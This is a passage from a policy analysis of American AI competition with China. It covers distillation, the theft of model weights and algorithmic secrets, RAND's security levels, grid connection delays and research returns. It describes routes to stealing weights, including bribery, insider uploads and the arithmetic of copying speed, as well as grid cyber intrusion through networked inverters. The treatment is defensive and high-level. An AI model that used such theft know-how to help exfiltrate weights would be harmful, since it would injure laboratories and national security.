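Nobody knows the true share, and the index is too imprecise for these to be forecasts. But in every row, the United States would still be ahead after the 90-day wait Amodei has suggested. Abu Baker makes a similar argument for a pause of about a month. He thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree to it among themselves without waiting for China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* agrees that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, but says Washington must get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint in return.

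The calculation is less reassuring for a long pause or a series of them. It also depends on the channels being closed. While the leading American models remain on sale, Chinese developers can keep distilling them until their own models are nearly as good, and a pause gives them more time. tilmanr and Schaeffer would therefore start with distillation, which they think plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is easier to stop than the other channels.

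## What counter-espionage protects and what it costs

Even if the US government blocked distillation and chip smuggling, a rival could still steal American technology by hacking a developer, recruiting its staff or hiring people who leave with files. Supporters of stronger counter-espionage argue that it protects the country's other AI spending, because a thief gets the results without paying for the compute that produced them.

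### What a thief gains

Some stolen assets help at once, while others are useless without chips or factories. The timings below are rough.

| Stolen asset | When it helps | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Within days or weeks | Chips to run the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | At the next training run, often months later | Chips to train a model, data and skilled engineers |
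| Chip designs | After several years | A factory able to make the chips |
| Knowledge in people's heads | Months after they join | Chips, and colleagues who can use the knowledge |

RAND (2024) points out that someone who has a model's weights needs only its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run it. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Russia lacks the chips and talent to train a frontier model but may have enough compute to run a stolen one. They also note that a country with more chips could still get better results from the same model.

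A stolen model also goes out of date. Chinese developers match American models about seven months later on average, so stealing one model saves them roughly seven months at most, and they would have to steal its successor too. A model that could do AI research by itself would be a much bigger loss, because it could speed up everything the thief developed afterwards. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that designs defences against state attackers, wrote its draft standard mainly with this case in mind (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

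Algorithmic secrets take longer to use but can improve every later model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a thief without enough chips could still sell a secret to someone who has them. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

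Chip designs would help China least for now, because its main shortage is in manufacturing, so knowledge of how to make chips is more useful to it. In lawsuits in 2003 and 2004, TSMC alleged that the founder and early employees of SMIC, now China's leading chipmaker, had taken TSMC's methods with them. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's most advanced process, though the suspected beneficiary was a Japanese equipment supplier rather than a Chinese company.

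### What the known cases show

The best-documented case of AI trade-secret theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer (not Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist). Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he would have needed a great many chips as well as the files.

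A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade-secret convictions, which Ding is appealing. The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and did not prove that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on an investment firm called MiraclePlus and on three related entities.

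The uploads in this case went on for eleven months, which is strong evidence that an insider can take a great deal without much skill. The case offers little evidence of a Chinese state campaign.

Outsiders have also gained access to AI companies' systems. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained details of its technology. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Using a model this way is far less serious than copying its weights.

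The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of weights from models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, go much further and conclude that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and visited a data centre with some of them.

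Nearly all the evidence cited for this comes from unnamed sources. Laboratory insiders said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former defence official judged that all the laboratories were severely penetrated. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws, one that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew of both flaws but left them open for months.

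Harris and Harris advise the government to assume that China already knows all American algorithmic secrets and has passed them on to its leading companies, though Harris and Harris have "no specific information" about which companies received them. They blacked out many passages in their report, so outsiders can't check much of the detail.

The lack of a confirmed theft does not refute the claims made in the interviews. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. But Chinese companies' own models still trail the best American ones by months, which is some evidence against regular theft, because China could use stolen weights immediately. Its government might still be using stolen models in secret. The interviews make a good case that the laboratories were easy to steal from, but they do not establish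 how much China has taken.

### The atomic precedent

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed information to the Soviets. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied the American design.

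In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that spying had saved the Soviet bomb programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later put the saving at one to two years. His estimate is supported by a 1951 test in which Soviet scientists exploded a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Other historians think spying saved less time, because the programme was short of uranium and would have had to wait for it anyway.

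The United States tested its first atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union tested its own. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the American lead would have been 61 to 73 months without it, so spying cut the lead by a fifth to a third.

The bomb design resembles an algorithmic secret, and uranium resembles chips. By this comparison, stolen methods help a rival less when it lacks the materials to use them, which is a reason to combine security with export controls. The precedent is less relevant to model weights, because a thief can run a copied model on chips it already owns, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories even with a drawing of the bomb.

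### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
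| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access to weights, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware |

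Thiergart and colleagues compare the attacker at SL5 to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. These attackers would also have access to systems their government had built over decades.

The speed limit at SL4 works because weights are large:

time to copy = size of the weights / permitted rate

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the hardware let only 1 megabit a second leave the building, copying would take 93 days. But the model could then write to only about 600 people at once, at 200 characters a second each. The limit therefore suits a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research much better than one it sells to millions.

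Ideas have no such protection, because one person can carry them out of the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic secrets. Their main method is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know all of it.

### Where the laboratories stand

Leading laboratories do not publish their own security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that they are at about SL3 in 2026. An older talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at SL2 to SL3. At either level, a capable state that made theft a priority would probably succeed.

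Anthropic's published security standard covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it excludes states that develop new attacks against a particular target, though the company expects to need protection from them later. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) found weaker commitments at other companies. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for comparable models.

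Nevo, who led the RAND study, gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. Companies bear only part of the harm from weak security, because a hidden flaw that a foreign state saves for wartime does them no harm in peacetime. And a company that pays for strong security when its competitors don't falls behind them. Both are reasons for the government to set a common standard or share the cost.

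### The price of resisting a state

An unnamed security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, because builders can't add some protections later, such as shielding against attackers who read a chip's radio emissions. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and require a joint effort by government and industry. The former Anthropic employee thought SL5 could take five years of research and development.

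The SL5 Task Force hopes to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants laboratories to do slow work, such as designing buildings and secure chips, early so that they could switch to full protection within six months of deciding to. Security specialists from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their contributions do not commit their companies to adopting it.

These sums are small beside the buildout. If secure facilities cost $30 billion, that would be about 4% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026. At the $12 billion or so that a leading laboratory pays for each extra month of lead through chips, the same money would buy 2.5 months. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, then

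break-even reduction in the chance of theft = 2.5 / 7 ≈ 36%

So if the new facilities reduced the chance of one such theft by more than 36 percentage points, for example from 60% to 20%, they would protect more of the lead than $30 billion of chips would add. They could also protect several generations of models, which would lower the threshold. But they would do little about secrets that employees carry in their heads.

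Cheaper measures should come first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their two lowest levels impose little burden, and that many defence contractors already work under restrictions like those at the third. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important step. Such a strategy would mostly take officials' time. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from several of the paper's other recommendations.

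### Slower research

Besides its financial cost, strict security would restrict how researchers live and work. At the fourth of the five levels for protecting secrets, staff would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places. The fifth level would ban remote work on protected secrets and might require researchers to live on site. It would also stop anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields.

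Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who mostly agreed that these measures would stop more spies and would be costly. The experts disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost.

Suppose that, in the illustrative case from the lead formula, security measures cut the leader's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 2.5-fold. After one year, the leader's effective compute would be a sixth lower than otherwise, and its lead would be about 1.1 months shorter. The loss would grow every year. Security would still lengthen the lead if it slowed the rival's algorithmic progress by at least as much, which it could do if the rival depended heavily on stolen ideas.

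The strictest protection also conflicts with how companies want to build. Under the Task Force's draft, each secure area that holds weights must be within a single facility, and any large transfer between areas must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which developers will probably need to do.

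### Foreign-born researchers and the China Initiative

Much of the talent that makes American laboratories worth spying on comes from abroad. A senior researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of researchers at leading laboratories were foreign-born and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers told them that Beijing pressures such people through their relatives in China, first by limiting the relatives' health care or careers and eventually by imprisoning them.

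Harris and Harris want much stricter vetting, but also faster clearances and a larger programme for admitting foreign specialists to sensitive work. They acknowledge a direct trade-off between security and talent. Nationality is a poor filter for spies. The atomic spies Hall and Greenglass were born in New York, while many of the foreign-born scientists at Los Alamos were essential to the bomb and never spied.

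The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how counter-espionage can go wrong. The department began it in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the roughly 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

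Many cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions and involved no stolen secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after charging him.

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues later published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Scientists with grievances may have been more likely to answer, and some who thought about leaving may stay. But if even a small share of these scientists moved to China, they would take with them the kind of knowledge the initiative was meant to protect.

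This record is an argument against broad suspicion of Chinese scientists but has little bearing on limits that apply to all staff. If no employee acting alone can copy model weights, for example, a laboratory has less need to guess who might be under pressure. Such limits would also have done more to stop Linwei Ding than a background check.

### Independent rediscovery

Security can stop a rival from copying an idea, but not from having the same idea. For any one secret,

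months that security saves = month the rival would discover it − month the rival would otherwise steal it

If a rival could steal a method in month 2 but would not discover it unaided until month 14, good security protects the leader's advantage for another 12 months. If the rival would discover it in month 4, security adds only two months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

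A secret lasts longest when the finished product does not reveal it, as with a subtle change to the training process. Other ideas become obvious on release, just as the destruction of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained it.

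Chinese researchers also make discoveries that American security could not have protected. Harris and Harris attribute a more than tenfold efficiency gain in DeepSeek's V3 model to three simple techniques, all of which DeepSeek published. They think American laboratories make this kind of advance internally and keep it secret. If American laboratories already had these techniques, keeping them secret no longer mattered once DeepSeek published them.

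## Electricity and the grid

Even the best-guarded laboratory gets nothing from chips it cannot switch on. Whether money for electricity competes with money for compute or makes it useful depends on which is scarcer:

running compute = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (power connected / power per chip)

Suppose a company owns a million H100-equivalents that need one kilowatt each, but its grid connection supplies only 700 megawatts. It can run only 700,000 of them. Buying another 100,000 chips would add no computing capacity, while another 100 megawatts would let it run 100,000 more of the chips it already owns. If the company had power to spare, more chips would add capacity and more power would not.

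Analysts disagree about whether a shortage of power or of chips limits AI compute more in the United States. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit. Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that the country already couldn't fully use its advantage in chips because power was so hard to find. The head of TSMC blames a shortage of chips instead. Both can be right, because the main shortage varies from site to site. Operators usually take delivery of chips at the end of construction, so a lack of power tends to delay a site's opening rather than leave chips sitting idle.

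### From a request to running chips

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and power stations could supply the site during the year's hours of highest demand without overloading anything else. If not, the utility works out what it must upgrade and agrees with the developer on who will pay. The utility then orders the equipment, builds the lines and a substation, and switches the site on. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, quotes Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, who says planning alone can take years because thousands of connected parts have to work together.

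According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a new data centre typically waits one to three years for a grid connection in the United States, and up to seven in Northern Virginia. New power stations also have to queue. Those that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to selling electricity, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s. Some requests in these queues are speculative. Industry insiders say that developers drop two-thirds of data centre requests when they have to pay to stay in line.

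Equipment is the next obstacle. Transformers reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a building can use, and manufacturers make the large ones to order. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found an average wait of 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the largest units. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a transformer ordered on the first day of construction would, on average, arrive about five months after the building was finished.

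Many developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines beside the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about 18 months to go from approval to running chips if it uses on-site power, and 30 months if it waits for the grid. They average the two to get their 24-month figure for a typical project. xAI installed about 460 megawatts of turbines at its first Colossus site in Tennessee. Texas regulators took 11 days to approve ten turbines for OpenAI's Abilene campus.

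Turbines are now scarce too. Large ones take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold all it can make through 2028. On-site power also costs more than grid power in most places, pollutes the air nearby, and needs spare turbines or batteries in case one fails. It works well at a few hundred megawatts but is much harder to provide for a campus that needs several gigawatts, so most operators plan to use it only until the grid connection is ready.

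Besides power problems, shortages of skilled labour and opposition from local residents delay data centre projects, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Fortune that 50–60% of projects will take longer than the one or two years companies hope for.

### What a year's delay costs

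The Carnegie financial model estimates how much an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries. It adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus the value of the business at the end, and discounts later years at about 6% a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the owner can initially rent out an Nvidia GB200 for $10 an hour, customers use 70% of the capacity, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. For each country they average two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on gas until the connection is ready.

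| Change to a 100-megawatt American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening is one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Opening is six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Companies can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million |

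Electricity generally costs less than 10% of what an American AI data centre earns, so it matters less than one might expect. The six-month figure looks odd beside the one-year figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the model discounts in whole years, so small changes in timing can produce jumps.

A short calculation gives nearly the same cost for a year's delay. The site is worth about $10 billion, and a delay moves all its income and spending back by a year:

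loss = $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million

The result therefore depends mostly on the discount rate and the value of the project, and much less on factors such as wages or land prices. It may be too low for a company like OpenAI, because it values computing time at its rental price. That leaves out what a developer loses if its next AI model, and the research that model could have done, also comes a year late.

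For a one-gigawatt campus, if the loss grows in proportion to size,

10 × $543 million ≈ $5.4 billion a year, or about $450 million a month

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the financial analysis is similar at this size because most costs rise with the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, which scales up a related cost model, warns that the relationship is "not totally linear". Even so, a year's delay at one such campus would cost its investors more than twice the annual budget of the main federal grid grant programme.

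The country would instead lose some of its lead. In the illustrative case from the lead formula, opening all the leader's new sites six months late shortened its lead by 2.7 months, about two-thirds of what doubling its compute would add. If power is delaying the sites, connecting them to the grid faster is a much cheaper way to gain that time than buying more chips.

### The ranking of countries

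The United Arab Emirates comes first in the Carnegie ranking and the United States second. A site in the Emirates is worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States. Finland and Canada follow, then India, and Germany is last. The order largely follows time to power, which is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth.

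The top places in the ranking are close, and the timings are uncertain. The American estimate draws on Epoch AI's list of large sites, which may favour unusually fast projects, and it fits states such as Texas better than it fits California. The Emirati estimate does not account for the war with Iran. In a scenario where a long war delays construction by a year and raises insurance and shipping costs, the Emirates fall to sixth.

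Tax policy can also matter more than the table suggests. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data centre operators, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site over half a billion dollars. That is about the value of a year's head start, but the Indian treasury would bear the cost.

### Faster connections

Some remedies depend more on new rules than on new spending. Engineers design grids for their busiest hours, so most of the time there is spare capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those sites could cut their use of the grid 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Operators could do this by using batteries or moving work to other regions. Such cuts would be harder for a service that customers rely on every minute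 than for a training run.

Texas connects new power stations before it has finished upgrading the lines, and tells them to produce less when the lines are full. Projects there wait two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the rest of the country. Britain made a similar change in 2010 and cut waits by five years. Unlike Texas, Britain pays power stations to switch off, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year.

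In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for connecting large customers, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) notes that the commission did not impose a single set of national terms. The effect will therefore depend on what each operator proposes, and new rules can't themselves increase the supply of transformers.

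### American and Chinese electricity

China generates far more electricity than the United States and is increasing its output faster. The table gives electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh). A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 4,514 TWh generated | 10,368 TWh used |
| Increase in generation | About 130 TWh | Almost 500 TWh |
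| New generating and storage capacity | 53 GW | 550 GW (generating only) |

The American total comes from S&P Global. *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (S&P Global, 2026) gives the Chinese total, and *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year* (IntelliNews, 2026) gives the increase in Chinese generation. The figures for new capacity come from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2026) and *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (Webull).

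China's tenfold lead in new capacity exaggerates its lead in new generation, because most of that capacity is wind and solar, which produce much less over a year than gas or nuclear plants of the same size. American plans to add a record 86 gigawatts in 2026 also exaggerate the likely gain in generation, since 51% of that is solar and another 28% is batteries, which only store electricity. The increase in generation is a better comparison. China's increase was equivalent to 57 gigawatts running all year, and America's to about 15.

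Growth in American electricity supply may not be enough for AI. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expects the power sector's output to rise by 163 TWh over 2026 and 2027, equivalent to adding about nine gigawatts of constant supply each year. Five years at that rate would add about 47 gigawatts. In *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Epoch AI considers more than 50 gigawatts of American AI capacity plausible by 2030, so AI alone could take nearly all the growth. Yet Gramlich expects data centres to account for only about half the growth in demand, with electric cars, heating and factories making up the rest. Either the country adds supply faster, data centres supply more of their own power, or some of them open late. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate a power shortfall of 44 gigawatts for American data centres between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star's *China's power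 edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

### Power without chips

China cannot yet turn most of this advantage into AI, because its shortage is in chips. Even if Huawei's less efficient chips needed two kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all those that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 would use only

880,000 × 2 kilowatts ≈ 1.8 gigawatts

That is about 3% of the growth in China's electricity supply in 2025. Data centres of all kinds use only 1.68% of the country's electricity, according to The Strategist, which also reports that competition between local governments has left many data centres idle.

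Cheap power helps Chinese companies use inferior chips. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy* describes energy subsidies that encourage them to use domestic chips even though those chips use more electricity. The subsidies make each chip cheaper to run but don't increase the number of chips.

The balance could shift towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory to ease by 2030, after which the main weakness of Huawei's chips would be their performance, three to four years behind Nvidia's. A country with plenty of electricity can partly make up for slow chips by running more of them. Miller cites forecasts that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. At two kilowatts each, that would run 200 million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the world had bought by the end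 of 2025, though China would still have to make them.

Chip imports could shift the balance much sooner. Three million Nvidia H200s, the quantity in the Council on Foreign Relations' export scenario, would need only about three gigawatts. China could probably power them at once, while an American buyer of the same chips might have to wait for a grid connection. Looser export controls would therefore help China most while American data centres were short of power.

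### Four-year chips and forty-year lines

Operators replace AI chips every three to six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre's building, power and cooling equipment last 15 years. Transmission lines and power stations commonly last for decades. Before interest and repairs, $1 billion of chips that last four years costs $250 million per year of use, while a $1 billion transmission line that lasts 40 years costs $25 million per year.

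If demand for AI falls, a factory, a town or a military base can use the electricity from a power line built for AI, whereas old AI chips have few other buyers. Grid spending is therefore a safer choice for a government unsure whether the forecasts about superintelligence are right. It is safest where several kinds of customer want the power, because a line to a remote data center may serve nobody if the center never opens.

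However, long-lived assets are slow to build. The United States added an average of 700 miles of transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years. New lines are therefore more useful in a long contest, while faster grid connections and better use of existing lines could help before 2030.

### Chinese equipment and cyber intrusion

The grid also needs protection for reasons other than AI. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, targeted American power, transport and finance networks. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, called it preparation of the battlefield in *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), a panel discussion at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. An attack that cut the power would stop factories and hospitals as well as any data centre without its own supply.

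Building the grid faster could increase the danger of an attack, because China dominates the market for much of the equipment. The riskiest parts are those that connect to a network. For example, an inverter converts the current from a solar panel or battery into the kind the grid uses, and its software takes commands over a network. Emma Stewart, a grid engineer on the panel, said an attacker needs a device it can communicate with, such as an inverter or a battery's control system, and can't do anything through the chemicals inside a battery. The brand name isn't a reliable guide to the risk, since a battery with a familiar American name may contain the same Chinese electronics.

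The panel's speakers opposed a ban on all Chinese equipment. Phoebe Benich, a co-author of the paper under discussion, would buy the controls at home, some other components from allies, and simple parts from anywhere. She argued that a cut in supplies would hurt over months or years, leaving time to find other sources, whereas someone with access to the controls could cause damage on the first day of a war. A blanket ban would slow construction and keep old equipment in place for longer. Much of that equipment is vulnerable because utilities connected it to networks it was never designed for, and intruders have exploited those weaknesses.

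This is a sensible way to divide the risk, though it requires utilities to know what is inside the equipment they buy. It would also cost more than buying the cheapest parts. Montgomery joked that his neighbours would rather stay on the Chinese supply chain than pay higher electricity bills.

### Who pays

Households already have reason to worry about their bills. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years, and customers bear the cost. *AI capex*, an anonymous online compilation, reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed about 45% of the $47.2 billion cost of the last three auctions to the growth of data centres. That is about $21 billion, or roughly $100 a year for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it. In 2025 PJM still couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet the demand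 it expected, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

Utilities are asking developers for more money in advance, so that other customers don't have to pay for equipment if a data centre never opens. The federal orders of June 2026 will also make large customers pay more of the cost of upgrades, according to Energy Central's *FERC Large Load Interconnection Action* (2026). However, Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*, reports that Microsoft itself has complained that new agreements for data centres in Wisconsin fail to protect other customers.

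If opening a one-gigawatt campus a year earlier is worth about $5.4 billion to its developer, the developer could spend a few billion on the necessary lines and substations and still gain. But a developer that pays only for its connection adds demand without adding supply, so auction prices would keep rising unless it also paid for new power stations.

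## What public spending on basic research returns

Basic research can take decades to pay off, and nobody knows in advance who will use the results, so companies do relatively little of it. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) reports that since the Second World War American companies have spent an average of 0.97% of GDP on developing products and 0.14% on basic research. Government spending on basic research averaged 0.23% of GDP.

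### Why companies underinvest

A company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) describe how customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them, competitors imitate it, and later inventors build on the idea. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that go to people who did not pay for the research.

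Suppose a study would cost a company $100 million and earn it $60 million, while other people gained $500 million. The company would not fund it, although the country would be much better off if it did.

Basic research has especially wide and unpredictable spillovers. Satellite navigation depends on Einstein's general theory of relativity, and the standard method of copying genes came from research on bacteria in Yellowstone National Park. A company that paid for either line of research would have had little chance of recovering its money.

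Companies can spend too much on research, for example when several race to make the same discovery. But most studies find that the benefits of company research to others outweigh this waste.

### What an average dollar returns

Jones and Summers imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves that year's spending, about 2.7% of GDP, but every later advance arrives a year late. Income per person normally grows by 1.8% a year, so Americans would be about 1.8% poorer in every future year than they would otherwise have been. With a discount rate of 5% a year for future benefits,

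benefit per dollar = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 ≈ $13.3

This assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and pays off at once. Jones and Summers then change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth and pays off at once | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| New ideas also require new equipment, so companies' net investment counts as a cost | $5.3 |
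| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year, so growth is faster than it looks | $18.1 |

They consider $5 a conservative estimate, and think $10 or even $20 is possible once better health and errors in measuring inflation are included.

The calculation covers all research and development, public and private, and only about 17% of that is basic research. It also gives the average return on existing spending, while Congress has to decide whether to spend more. Jones and Summers argue that the next dollar may return about as much as the average one because nobody can reliably pick the best projects in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups hardly predicted which would succeed. This is a good argument for a moderate increase, but a sudden doubling might return less per dollar because it takes years to train more scientists.

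### What civilian research did for productivity

Fieldhouse (Texas A&M University) and Mertens (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) try to measure the effect of government research on growth. Simply comparing research budgets with growth would be misleading, because Congress may spend more on research when the economy needs a stimulus or when a promising technology has already appeared.

They therefore studied budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made each of 257 large changes in research funding at five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 changes that Congress made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. They then tracked productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, for 15 years after each remaining change.

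When extra civilian funding raised the government's total stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Some of that gain came from schools, roads and other public works, which expanded at the same time. After removing their effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% increase in the civilian part of the stock raises output by about 0.06%. The civilian stock has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so 1% of it is 0.039% of GDP. A rough version of their calculation is then

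yearly return = 0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5, or about 150%

*The Returns to Government R&D* estimates the return at 140% to 210%, which means that an extra dollar of research stock adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year. The first version, in 2023, gave a range of 150% to 300%. The paper also attributes at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since World War II to civilian government research.

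These returns are very high, but they have limits as a guide to policy. Civilian research here includes applied research and development, so the figures do not isolate basic research. Much of the evidence comes from NASA's budget, which changed enormously during the space race. Leaving NASA out of the main analysis barely changes the estimate but makes it less certain. In a version that also separates civilian from defence research, leaving NASA out widens the uncertainty range enough to include zero.

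In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, the same two economists, Fieldhouse and Mertens, apply their results to the CHIPS and Science Act. They estimate that if Congress funded all the research increases the act authorised, American productivity would be 0.2–0.4% higher after seven years or more. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that would be worth roughly $65–130 billion a year.

### Defence research and private investment

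Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research raises business productivity within 15 years. Secrecy limits how far its results spread, and most of the extra money goes to developing particular systems. The main purpose of defence research, though, is better weapons, which productivity figures do not measure.

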